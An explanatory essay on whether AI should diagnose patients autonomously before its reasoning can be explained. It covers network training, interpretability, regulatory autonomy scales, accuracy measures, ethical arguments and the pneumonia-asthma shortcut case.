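# When AI could diagnose patients without a doctor, and whether its reasoning must be explained first

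## What opacity and autonomy mean in medical diagnosis

In autonomous diagnosis, software produces a medical finding about a patient, and the finding takes effect before any doctor has reviewed the case. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes tuberculosis screening programmes in Tanzania in which software classifies a person's chest X-ray, and the person may then go on to further tests, or go home, without a radiologist or clinical officer having looked at the image. If the patient asked why the software had classified her X-ray as it did, very likely nobody could tell her, including the engineers who built it. Some people think medicine should not permit autonomous diagnosis until somebody can answer that question, while others would accept it if there were good evidence that the software is usually right.

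According to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, regulators have already authorised autonomous diagnosis for a few narrow tasks, and the first in the United States was reading retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. So the open question is which tasks qualify, and on what grounds.

### How a network turns an image into a score

Most of the software at issue is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Take the chest X-ray. The computer stores it as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each point. These numbers enter the first of many layers of small units that engineers call neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function that works roughly as a threshold. With three inputs, its output is

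σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights, b the constant and σ the threshold function. The results feed the next layer. The last layer yields a single number between 0 and 1, which the developers treat as a score for tuberculosis.

Before training, the score is meaningless, because the weights have arbitrary starting values. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe what happens next. Developers collect images that already carry a correct label, say 1 for tuberculosis and 0 for no tuberculosis. A loss function measures how far each score lies from its label: with the squared loss, a score of 0.3 for a patient who has the disease costs (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. An algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, then works out for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss,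 and shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − (learning rate × slope of the loss for that weight)

The computer repeats this many times over the whole collection. The developers then test the network on a test set of images not used in training. If it does well, they accept it. Otherwise, they change settings such as the learning rate or the number of layers and train it again.

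Nobody enters a rule such as "a cavity in the upper lung suggests tuberculosis". If the finished network contains an equivalent of that rule, it is spread across the weights.

Developers train a language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, in much the same way, but on text instead of images. They split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each input is a stretch of text, and the correct label is the token that came next. In use, the model produces one token, adds it to the text, computes the next, and so on. A chatbot writes a paragraph about a rash this way, including the diagnosis.

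Anyone who has a neural network's weights can recompute any of its outputs, given enough time. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) grants that networks are fully transparent as mathematics, but argues that the formula has, in general, no intelligible interpretation in terms of what it models. A weight of 0.031 between two neurons in the middle layers does not stand for a fever, a shadow or anything else a doctor has a word for. Single neurons are not much easier to interpret. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues explain that a neuron in a language model typically serves many seemingly unrelated functions, perhaps because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons.

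Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have got further than most in following a model's steps. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku and used it to trace how a prompt led to an answer. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the trace led through an internal pattern for Texas to the answer "Austin". When the researchers swapped in the pattern for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step. But the method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small fraction of the model's computation.

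*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Anthropic tool that turns a model's internal states, which are long lists of numbers, into sentences. The team trained it to write descriptions from which a second network could rebuild the numbers. This training does not directly favour faithful descriptions, meaning ones that report what in fact produced the output, although the team found the descriptions informative in tests. In December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced that Anthropic's interpretability group had shifted from its long-standing aim of fully understanding such mechanisms to work that could help with safety within about 18 months. A complete account of how a large model reached a diagnosis is probably still some way off.

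### Two kinds of opacity, and secrecy

People who call a medical AI system a black box may be objecting to different things. In *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) distinguish two kinds of opacity. A model has *training opacity* when experts cannot say how its training data led to its parameters, and *inference opacity* when they cannot say why a particular input leads to a particular output.

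Training opacity arises because small changes in the data, even in the order of the images, can leave the network with different weights. Stein and Raidl add that training is also sensitive to the starting weights, and that each adjustment depends on earlier ones. They argue that these features are part of how networks learn, so some of the opacity may be irreducible. Even designers with full access to every step of training struggle to explain what they observe.

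Inference opacity has more to do with size. A diagnostic model often contains millions of parameters, too many for any doctor to keep in mind while tracing how the model processes an X-ray. Inference can be opaque even when anyone can say where each parameter came from. For example, every parameter of a statistical model might be a simple count from patient records, such as the number of people with the disease who had a cough, but nobody could take in how a million such counts combine for one patient.

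The woman with the X-ray is asking about inference opacity, since she wants to know about her own image. Training opacity should worry a regulator more, because it means developers cannot predict what their network will learn from the data.

Secrecy is a separate problem from opacity. A company may refuse to publish its model or training data unless a law or contract compels it to. Publication would not remove either kind of opacity, because the published file would contain the same unreadable weights. A firm can also keep secret a ten-line scoring rule that any nurse would understand at a glance. In practice, the two problems often occur together. Many new medical devices run on general-purpose models from other companies, and Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that these companies vary in how much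 they disclose about training data and design. A device's maker may therefore not understand its main component, both because the supplier withholds information and because the model itself is opaque.

Brown and Yamoah write that nobody in the Tanzanian programmes tells patients that software has analysed their X-ray, or how often the software is wrong. This is a simpler failure of communication, and fixing it requires no advance in computer science.

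### Interpretable models and explanations after the fact

One response to opacity is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to see how each input changes the output. A hypothetical scoring system for tuberculosis might give two points for a cough lasting over two weeks, two for weight loss, one for fever and three for living with an infected person, and refer anyone with four points or more. A patient with a long cough and a fever scores three, and both she and her doctor can see that weight loss would have led to a referral. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that designers should build models that are interpretable from the start wherever the stakes are high.

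A decision tree, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, is the standard example of an interpretable model, but most readers couldn't follow one with thousands of branches. Hatherley and colleagues also note that transparent models have in some cases been less accurate than black boxes on complex tasks.

The other response keeps the opaque model and adds a post hoc explanation, which a second method produces after the model has given its output. For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, a coloured overlay that marks the areas with the most influence on the result. For models that use a list of facts about the patient, a common method is SHAP (short for Shapley additive explanations), which divides the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction among those facts. Suppose the average predicted risk is 10 per cent and one patient's is 35 per cent.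 SHAP might attribute 12 of the 25 extra percentage points to her age, 8 to her blood pressure and 5 to smoking. Both methods are local, meaning that they explain one output at a time. Global methods are meant to describe the model's behaviour as a whole, for example by plotting how predicted risk changes with age across all patients.

Rudin objects to post hoc explanations partly on logical grounds. An explanation that matched the model completely would be the model, and nobody would need the original. The explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere, and the user generally cannot tell where. Even an accurate saliency map leaves out a lot, since it marks a patch of lung without showing what about that patch mattered. Hatherley and colleagues reply that human experts' explanations also often fail to match the process behind their judgments, and that an approximation can still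 help a doctor predict how a system will behave. Researchers still dispute how much these explanations help in practice, but both sides can accept that an account of how a model reached its output does not establish that the output is true.

### From advice to action without review

The usefulness of an explanation depends partly on who receives it. A radiologist who sees a saliency map highlight the wrong part of the chest can overrule the software, but a patient using such software alone on her phone usually cannot.

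The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, sketched a scale of independence in August 2026. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper and sets no policy, but the four steps that Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists from it are a useful ladder:

- Non-directive: the software gives information without pointing to an action, such as a score for the risk of future heart disease.
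- Action-directing: the output steers someone towards a particular step, such as going to an emergency department.
- Action-taking under supervision: the software does something itself, for instance placing an order for a test, while a health professional oversees it.
- Fully autonomous: the software acts and nobody supervises.

The lower steps have no sharp boundaries between them. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports the FDA's view that an output can become more directive by becoming more specific or personal, even if it avoids words like "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not change this. A conversation can also move from general information to instructions over several turns.

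The ladder ranks software by what it does, not by whether a doctor has reviewed the case. A program that tells a patient at home that her symptoms need no treatment is on the second step because it only directs an action. It is still autonomous diagnosis, because she may act on the advice before any doctor sees her case.

The American Medical Association (AMA) uses the word "autonomous" more loosely. Its taxonomy for billing codes, *CPT Appendix S*, which a panel revised in May 2026, has three autonomous levels. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a physician or other qualified professional must accept or reject it, so a clinician still makes the decision. At Level II, the software gives a reasonable opportunity to stop an action before it happens. At Level III, it starts the action itself and continues unless a professional intervenes. Level II can still amount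 to autonomous diagnosis, because a doctor can veto the action but doesn't have to review the case.

Brown and Yamoah define an autonomous diagnostic agent as a system that analyses a patient's data without a clinician's input at the time and produces an output for someone to act on, with no mandatory human review between the output and the action. The word "mandatory" matters because a review that exists on paper may lapse in a crowded clinic. They argue that accountability usually follows the person who decides, so when no person decides, it becomes unclear who answers for a mistake.

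Whether software is autonomous is separate from whether it deals directly with the patient. The Tanzanian X-ray software is autonomous, but the patient comes to a screening site and may never see a computer screen. In Ghana, mobile networks and health platforms offer autonomous chatbots that deal directly with patients, taking down their symptoms and issuing recommendations or referrals without a clinician. An app that questioned a patient at home but withheld its conclusion until a doctor approved it would be direct without being autonomous. The FDA likewise treats use by patients as a possible risk factor of its own. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) attributes this to the possibility that patients are less able than professionals to judge whether an output is reliable.

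### Measuring whether the software is right

If nobody reviews the individual case, confidence in the result has to come from tests on other people's cases. The basic measures are easiest to see with numbers. Suppose 1,000 people go through a screening programme, 100 of whom have the disease (the figures are invented):

| | Have the disease | Do not have it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Software flags | 90 | 90 |
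| Software clears | 10 | 810 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of sick people the test flags, here 90 of 100, or 90 per cent. *Specificity* is the share of healthy people it clears, here 810 of 900, also 90 per cent. But half of the 180 people with a positive result are healthy. If only 10 of the 1,000 had the disease and both measures stayed the same, the software would flag 9 sick people and 99 healthy ones, and a positive result would be wrong eleven times out of twelve. So software that is reasonable to use in a specialist clinic, where the disease is more common, can produce too many false alarms in the general population.

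The two measures also trade off against each other. A network produces a score, and people choose the cut-off above which it counts as positive. A lower cut-off catches more sick people but also flags more healthy ones. Researchers therefore often report the area under the ROC curve, which covers all possible cut-offs. It is the chance that a randomly chosen sick person gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Brown and Yamoah cite an early study of the tuberculosis program CAD4TB in Tanzania that found a value of 0.84, where 0.5 would be guessing and 1 would be perfect. That figure does not determine where to set the cut-off, and without a doctor present, setting it means deciding how many missed cases to accept in exchange for fewer false alarms.

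Good results on a test set from the hospital that supplied the training images may be partly due to that hospital's machines or mix of patients. *External validation* means testing the model on patients from places or times that the training data did not cover. If sensitivity in the invented example fell from 90 to 75 per cent at a second hospital, the software would miss 25 of every 100 sick people there instead of 10, and nobody could have predicted this from the original test.

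External validation can still be retrospective, meaning that researchers run the software on old records whose outcomes they already know. In a *prospective trial*, they fix the software and the measures of success beforehand, enrol patients as they arrive and record what happens. What the FDA calls shadow deployment falls between the two. The software runs on live cases in a working clinic but doesn't affect anyone's care, so this is a fairly safe way to find errors. However, it cannot show what patients do after a false all-clear, because no patient receives one during the test.

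## The argument that autonomous diagnosis should wait

People who want to delay autonomous diagnosis can accept that an AI system may make fewer mistakes than a doctor. In *Medical artificial intelligence and the black box problem*, Xu and Shuttleworth (2024) argue that the system's opacity can still harm patients, and that ethicists have underestimated this harm. They say the system's errors may in some cases be more serious than a doctor's, and that patients lose some of their autonomy when nobody can explain a diagnosis to them. They add that the lack of an explanation may burden patients psychologically and financially.

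These claims alone do not imply that autonomous diagnosis should wait. The argument must also say that researchers should solve the opacity problem while doctors still mediate between the software and patients, and that only then should the software diagnose without a doctor. The reconstruction below combines Xu and Shuttleworth's claims with premises that other writers defend or that the conclusion requires. The ordering should not be attributed to Xu and Shuttleworth.

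1. The most capable diagnostic systems are opaque.
2. An opaque system can do more harm than doctors even if it makes fewer errors, because its errors can be worse.
3. Patients are entitled to enough information to make their own decisions, and an unexplained output leaves some of it out.
4. A doctor who reviews each case reduces both problems, by catching some errors and by giving the patient reasons that do not depend on the software.
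5. Autonomous diagnosis removes the doctor and leaves the opacity.
6. Researchers can develop explanations good enough to do this part of the doctor's work, and can do so more safely while doctors still review the cases.
7. Evidence that a system is usually right cannot take the place of such explanations.

Therefore, autonomous diagnosis should wait until researchers have solved the opacity problem in physician-mediated diagnosis, where the AI advises a doctor who decides.

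The argument for waiting assumes that good explanations are possible and that evidence of reliability cannot replace them. If they were impossible, the argument would support a permanent ban, and if evidence of reliability were enough, it would support better trials. The word "solved" is also vague. A complete account may never arrive, so it is more reasonable to take "solved" to mean that someone can give a faithful account of the main factors behind each output.

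### Rarer errors that do more harm

Xu and Shuttleworth use a thought experiment to argue that a more accurate system can still make the more harmful misdiagnoses. Some arithmetic shows how this could outweigh the gain in accuracy. The expected harm per patient is

error rate × mean severity of an error

Suppose doctors misdiagnose 8 per cent of patients and each error does 1 unit of harm on average, while the AI misdiagnoses 4 per cent and each error does 3 units on average (these figures are invented).

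| | Errors per 1,000 patients | Mean severity | Total harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Doctors | 80 | 1 | 80 |
| AI | 40 | 3 | 120 |

The AI makes half as many errors as the doctors but does 50 per cent more harm. At these error rates, the two would do equal harm if the AI's errors were twice as severe as the doctors'. If they were only one and a half times as severe, the AI would do 60 units of harm and patients would be better off with it.

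There are some reasons to expect an AI's errors to be worse than a doctor's. The tumours that radiologists miss are often faint, but a network that learned to respond to something irrelevant might miss a large one. If a patient fails to improve, the next doctor can check the first doctor's written reasons, but can't do so when an AI has given an all-clear without explanation. A fault in one program can also affect patients in hundreds of clinics before anyone notices, although the developer can then correct it everywhere with one update, which nobody can do with a thousand doctors.

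But none of this follows from opacity alone. An opaque network might make milder errors than a scoring rule simple enough to fit on an index card. Investigators can find out how severe the network's errors are without an explanation of how it works, by following the patients and grading what happened to them. Suppose 30 of the AI's 40 errors did 1 unit of harm each and the other 10 did 9 units each, which gives the total of 120. The developers then lower the cut-off for a positive result, without making the network any less opaque, and the serious misses fall from 10 to 5. Total harm falls to 75 units plus any harm from the additional false alarms. If that added harm is less than 5 units, the AI now does less harm than the doctors.

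The severity premise is harder to dismiss for errors too rare to show up in a trial. If a system makes a fatal mistake in one patient out of 50,000, a trial with 5,000 patients has about a one in ten chance of including even one case. An explanation might reveal the fault earlier. A deliberate search for unusual cases might too, but investigators would need some idea of what to look for.

### What the patient can be told

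The claim about informed choice raises a problem for doctors as well as for software. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch assume for the sake of argument that AI will surpass doctors in accuracy, reliability and knowledge. They argue that doctors would then have a duty to follow it, other things being equal, much as a general practitioner defers to a specialist's reading of a scan. But many doctors believe in patient-centred medicine, in which doctor and patient share what they know and decide together, and Bjerring and Busch think this conflicts with the duty to follow AI.

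Their example is a patient, Mary. A network estimates her risk of an aggressive breast cancer at 92 per cent, using hundreds of variables in combinations that no researcher can interpret. When Mary asks why her risk is so high, her doctor can say little more than that the network is very accurate. In a second version, the network ranks her treatment options and gives removing both breasts the highest chance of success. Mary would much prefer hormonal treatment. Her doctor can describe the side effects of each option but can't tell her why hormonal treatment scored so low, which is what she most needs to know before agreeing to surgery.

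Bjerring and Busch expressly leave aside systems that replace doctors. Mary, the patient in their example, has a doctor, but that doesn't help her make an informed choice. This is a difficulty for the argument for waiting, which relies on doctors to make opaque systems tolerable. If a doctor who defers to a better system has no reasons to pass on, the objection about informed choice also applies when a doctor uses the system to diagnose.

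Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, largely accepts this consequence. Chan's central claim is that effective and respectful care requires a doctor to be able to explain a diagnosis or a recommended treatment. An explanation can help a patient who would otherwise refuse to believe bad news, and there is evidence that patients are more likely to keep to a treatment when their doctor answers all their questions. Chan would therefore allow doctors to use opaque AI in only two situations:

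- As a "co-pilot", where the AI suggests something and the doctor can independently confirm it. The comparison is with a spellchecker, whose corrections a writer can recognise as right without knowing how the program works.
- For patients in dire straits, whose outlook is so poor that they have little to lose by giving up an explanation. They must give informed consent, and the other conditions could resemble those for experimental therapies.

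The co-pilot rule makes the doctor responsible for supplying the reasons that the software lacks, but it gives up much of the software's benefit. A doctor can only confirm what medical knowledge already supports, and Chan acknowledges that these systems are attractive partly because they might find what doctors could not. If the AI and the doctor still disagree after the doctor has consulted a colleague, Chan thinks the doctor may follow their own judgment. In a field where the AI was known to be much more accurate, many patients would then get the worse diagnosis.

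Other writers think this asks too much of informed consent. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers and found no consensus on whether medical AI must be explainable, and no trend over time. They point out that doctors already give many diagnoses they cannot fully explain. An idiopathic illness has no known cause, and doctors reach a diagnosis of exclusion by ruling out the alternatives with tests. By some estimates, up to two-thirds of patients never get a biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms. These patients can still consent to treatment, as long as they know its likely benefits and harms. *Epistemic (in)justice, social identity and the Black Box problem in patient care* argues instead that an "informed" decision requires information about how the AI reached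 its output.

Blackman and Veerapen's comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks consent requires a known cause, but a weaker one to anyone who wants reasons for the diagnosis. A doctor who diagnoses irritable bowel syndrome by exclusion may not know what causes it, but can tell the patient which tests came back negative and what they ruled out. Mary's doctor can't offer anything like that. How much this matters probably depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to have a follow-up scan after a positive screening test may need little beyond the error rates, while someone choosing between surgery and tablets needs much more.

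A more modest demand is that a decision be *justifiable* to the patient, meaning compatible with her values, even if nobody can trace the computation behind it. Chan mentions the worry that a system might rank treatments by how long patients survive when a patient cares more about avoiding pain. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, reply that the fault here is the lack of choice, and that a system could offer several options along with their risks. This seems right but incomplete, because without a doctor the software would still have to find out what the patient wants.

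A false alarm can impose psychological and financial burdens. A woman whose phone app reports probable cancer without giving reasons may be frightened for weeks. She may also pay for more tests than she needs, because the doctor she sees next cannot tell which finding to check. These harms are real, but investigators can measure them and count them when rating how severe an error is. An explanation is not necessarily the only remedy, since a quick, free second test might help her more.

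### Somebody to appeal to

Blackman and Veerapen complain that many papers confuse opaque AI with automated decisions. They accept unexplained tools in a doctor's hands, because the doctor considers the output together with everything else about the patient. They compare such tools to clinical guidelines. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone, and doctors follow or depart from them as the case requires.

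They do not accept autonomous black boxes, on grounds of procedural fairness and fundamental rights. A patient should be able to understand a decision and appeal against it, which she can do if a person made it and can answer for it. They find the European Union's data protection regulation hard to interpret, partly because the passage usually cited for a right to explanation is in a non-binding recital. They think the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which requires free and informed consent in medicine, is a stronger legal basis for opposing autonomous black boxes.

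Of these positions, theirs comes closest to the order proposed in the argument for waiting, since it treats the same opaque tool differently depending on whether a doctor is there. But the reason they give is a better argument for giving patients access to a person than for explaining the network. If a patient could have a clinician repeat the diagnosis from scratch within a day or two, she would have a meaningful appeal even if neither of them ever learned why the software reached its result. The main weakness of this arrangement is that a patient who receives a false all-clear may see no reason to ask for a second opinion until she is much sicker.

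### Reliability without explanation

Much of this literature responds to the philosopher Alex John London, who argues that accuracy matters more than explanation. His best-known examples, which Chan reports, are aspirin, which doctors prescribed for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and lithium, which they still prescribe as a mood stabiliser although researchers cannot explain its effect. London also thinks that a good explanation can do harm. In a passage that Blackman and Veerapen quote, he recalls that surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

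Chan, like Bjerring and Busch, answers that ordinary medicine is less opaque than this suggests. A doctor who prescribes lithium knows what the patient suffers from, roughly who took part in the trials and how often the drug worked. She can therefore give reasons for prescribing it to this patient, even though nobody knows how it works. Blackman and Veerapen respond that a doctor can also compare a patient with the people in an AI system's training data. Chan answers this kind of point by arguing that a doctor who knows those people's ages still can't tell whether age affected the output.

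Drugs also differ from networks in that a tablet has the same composition in every hospital, while a network's accuracy depends on the images it receives. According to one of the papers in Blackman and Veerapen's review, performance can drop severely even at another hospital in the same city. Blackman and Veerapen answer that openness about how developers built and tested a system would reveal such weaknesses better than explanations of its outputs. This is a good reply, but in making it they concede that one successful trial supports a drug more than it supports a diagnostic network.

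Aspirin may be a better comparison for autonomous diagnosis than lithium, because people buy it without seeing a doctor. This is acceptable because aspirin has a long record of use, a limited set of purposes and a leaflet with instructions on when to stop taking it and get help. Software could in principle meet similar conditions without anyone explaining its weights.

Durán and Jongsma turn the appeal to reliability into a theory of when to believe an opaque system. They call it computational reliabilism. A doctor may trust a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. The past results must also reflect more than luck, because only then do they raise the chance that the next ones will be right:

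P(next results trustworthy | reliable process) > P(next results trustworthy | earlier success was luck)

Four things count as evidence of reliability:

- verification and validation, meaning comparison with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result is an artefact of how the developers built the model
- a record of successful and unsuccessful uses
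- the judgment of experts

They also argue against relying on post hoc explanations, because another algorithm produces them and someone has to show that it represents the original system correctly. If showing this takes a further explanation, the same question arises, so at some point people have to rely on testing.

Durán and Jongsma oppose replacing doctors with autonomous diagnosis. They argue that an algorithm's reliability justifies believing its result but does not by itself justify acting on it. Suppose an algorithm correctly reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become infected. Both groups are putting safety first, and the algorithm's accuracy does not settle which of them is right, so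 somebody has to weigh the risks for this baby.

This objection is strongest when the right action depends on the individual patient. It is weaker for a screening programme that gives everyone above a fixed score the same confirmatory test. Choosing the cut-off is still a value judgment, but people can make it publicly and once for the whole programme.

Blackman and Veerapen add a mathematical reason not to insist on explainable systems. The explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so

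best accuracy among explainable models ≤ best accuracy among all models

This is true, but developers never search through all possible models, and the best one they find might be explainable. The inequality also concerns accuracy, whereas patients care about their health. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* argues that a less accurate but interpretable system may in some cases lead to better outcomes, because the benefit depends on how doctors interpret the output and how patients receive it. Suppose an opaque system correctly diagnoses 95 per cent of sick patients, but only 70 per cent of those believe the diagnosis and get treatment. About 67 per cent of sick patients benefit. If an interpretable system correctly diagnoses 90 per cent, and 85 per cent of those believe it and get treatment, about 77 per cent benefit. A trial that measured patients' health, rather than only the software's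 accuracy, could test whether they behave this way.

### Grading tools by risk

Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu, in *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, propose judging a tool by the risk of putting it into use instead of by whether anyone can interpret it. A hospital would first check the scientific case for the tool and the practical obstacles to using it, then estimate its harms and benefits. Their formula for risk resembles the harm calculation above, with one more term:

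risk = probability of harm × severity × uncertainty

Uncertainty here is 1 divided by the evaluators' confidence in the estimates, which is rated from 0 to 1. Suppose early studies suggest that an AI system errs in 4 per cent of cases with a mean severity of 1.5, but the evaluators' confidence is only 0.5. The risk is 0.04 × 1.5 × 2 = 0.12. For doctors, with an error rate of 8 per cent, a mean severity of 1 and evaluators' confidence of 0.9, it is about 0.09. If larger trials confirmed the AI's figures and raised confidence to 0.9, its risk would fall to about 0.07, and it would become the preferred option even if no one understood its network any better.

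The formula shouldn't be taken too literally. Allen and colleagues calculate expected benefit as the same product, so a benefit would seem to grow as the evidence for it weakened. They set no numerical thresholds and leave clinicians to discuss and make the final judgment. They would still consider using the tool where experts reasonably disagree about whether its benefits outweigh its risks, which a cautious regulator might find too permissive.

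Their main example is Consent-GPT, a proposed chatbot that would talk patients through the risks of surgery and seek their consent. They rate it as a moderate risk, so it would need approval from a research ethics committee and a comparison with ordinary consent conversations, for instance in a randomised trial. At first, the surgeon would review every patient's consent. Later, the surgeon might need to review only the conversations that the software, a clinician or the patient had flagged as difficult. Patients could always choose to talk to a person instead.

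Like the argument for waiting, this plan starts with close supervision and allows more independence later, but it doesn't require anyone to solve the opacity problem in between. It depends heavily on escalation, which means handing difficult cases to a human clinician. If the software confidently gave a wrong answer and the patient believed it, nobody would escalate the case.

### The cost of waiting

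The harm from a delay depends on what care patients have in the meantime. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 of 1,000 people have a disease, missing a sick person does 9 units of harm, and a false alarm does 1. Everyone who is correctly flagged gets treatment. A doctor's sensitivity and specificity are both 95 per cent, and the software's are both 90 per cent.

| | Sick people missed | Healthy people flagged | Total harm |
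|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Doctor | 5 | 45 | 90 |
| Software | 10 | 90 | 180 |
| No diagnosis | 100 | 0 | 900 |

The software does twice as much harm as the doctor, but a fifth as much as having nobody. Waiting for something better makes sense where people can easily see a doctor. But where doctors are hard to reach, as in places with few radiologists, requiring one may leave patients with no diagnosis at all.

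Opaque software could have a hidden fault. Suppose it misses 60 of the 100 sick people. Total harm is then 630 units, still less than the 900 without the software. But a false all-clear can be worse than no test, because someone told she is healthy may ignore symptoms that would otherwise have made her travel to a distant hospital. If this doubles the harm of each missed case to 18 units, the faulty software does 1,170 units of harm, and people would have been better off without it. A shortage of doctors is therefore a strong reason to test such software soon, but it doesn't justify skipping the tests.

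Waiting would harm patients in rich countries too, since doctors there make many mistakes. Chan cites a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which estimates that 5 per cent of American adults who seek outpatient care each year experience a diagnostic error, and that such errors contribute to about 10 per cent of patient deaths. However, the argument for waiting applies only to autonomous diagnosis, so doctors could use AI to reduce these errors in the meantime. Delay would therefore mainly harm people who cannot get an appointment, or who wait so long for one that it no longer helps.

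Chan's exception for patients in dire straits might extend to some of these people. Chan means patients whose doctors have run out of good options, but someone with no doctor also loses little by giving up an explanation that nobody was going to offer her. But the records of vulnerable groups are often poor or missing, according to one of the papers Blackman and Veerapen review, so the software may work worst for the people with the most to gain from autonomous diagnosis. Blackman and Veerapen note that an explainable model trained on the same data would have the same problem.

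### What the argument needs to be true

The argument for waiting depends on several empirical claims, so philosophy alone cannot settle it. One claim is that doctors catch the errors of opaque systems. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* argues that explanations allow doctors to assess an output critically and adapt it to the patient. But Blackman and Veerapen cite findings that clinicians struggle to distinguish accurate from inaccurate AI predictions and that inaccurate ones can mislead them. Chan also expects inexperienced doctors to be especially prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong. If doctors approve most of the errors that reach them, physician-mediated diagnosis protects patients much less than the argument assumes. That would weaken the case for treating it differently from autonomous diagnosis, but it would not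 make autonomous diagnosis any safer.

The argument also depends on researchers being able to produce adequate explanations. HealthITAnalytics' *Navigating the black box AI debate in healthcare* describes a 2021 article in which researchers from Harvard, MIT and the University of Adelaide called this a "false hope" with current methods, at least for decisions about individual patients. They warned that people shown an explanation tend to assume the model used the feature they would have found important themselves. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, by Hatherley and colleagues, is more favourable. According to a summary of the paper, even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. Patients using the software alone may not get that benefit.

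Finally, the argument depends on the assumption that validation cannot replace explanation. According to the editorial *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare*, Pierce and colleagues think that accuracy is sufficient for treating today's patients, and that the best reason to want explanations is to improve care for future ones. An audit of AI systems that classify skin images suggests that explanations have a more immediate use. HealthITAnalytics reports that researchers from Stanford and the University of Washington combined generative AI with human expertise to find which image features most influenced the systems. Clinicians also use some of these features, but others were undesirable. Developers could use such an audit to correct a system before any patient relied on it. Tests at other hospitals might have exposed the same faults if the misleading features were absent there, but if the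 features were present at every test site, the results would have looked good and hidden the faults.

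## Pneumonia and COVID-19 models that relied on the wrong cues

Two well-known groups of medical models scored well on their test sets for reasons that could have endangered patients. Neural networks that predicted deaths from pneumonia had almost certainly learned to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma. Researchers found this fault by reading a simpler model trained for the same task. Networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays were largely detecting which collection an X-ray came from. Researchers first noticed this fault when the networks did badly on X-rays from other hospitals.

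### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a research project compared several kinds of model for predicting whether a patient with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues report that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, the neural networks had an area under the ROC curve of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each fact about the patient a fixed weight.

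The project also tried a method that produced readable rules. According to one rule, patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true of the patients in the records because doctors had usually sent people with both conditions straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without hospital care, people with asthma are at much higher risk, so a hospital that followed the rule would have sent home some of the patients who most needed to be admitted.

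The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the data, but they rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead, in which they could simply change the weight on asthma.

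Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an *additive model* on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from the project. An additive model gives each fact about the patient its own score and adds the scores up:

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + …

Each f is a curve that a doctor can look at on a graph. In logistic regression it would have to be a straight line, whereas here it can stay flat until the age of 50 and then climb. The team's version also had ten terms for pairs of facts, such as age combined with cancer. A standard formula turns the total into a probability of death:

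probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−risk score))

For an 86-year-old woman with a fever above 41.5°C, the model starts from a baseline of about −2.2, then adds about 0.35 for her age and about 1 for the fever. If all the other terms are zero, her total is −0.85, which is a 30 per cent risk of death. If she also has asthma and the asthma term is −0.3 (an invented figure), her total falls to −1.15 and her risk to 24 per cent. Anyone who looks at the asthma graph can see that it wrongly shows asthma lowering the risk. An expert can delete the term or redraw its graph so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the other terms.

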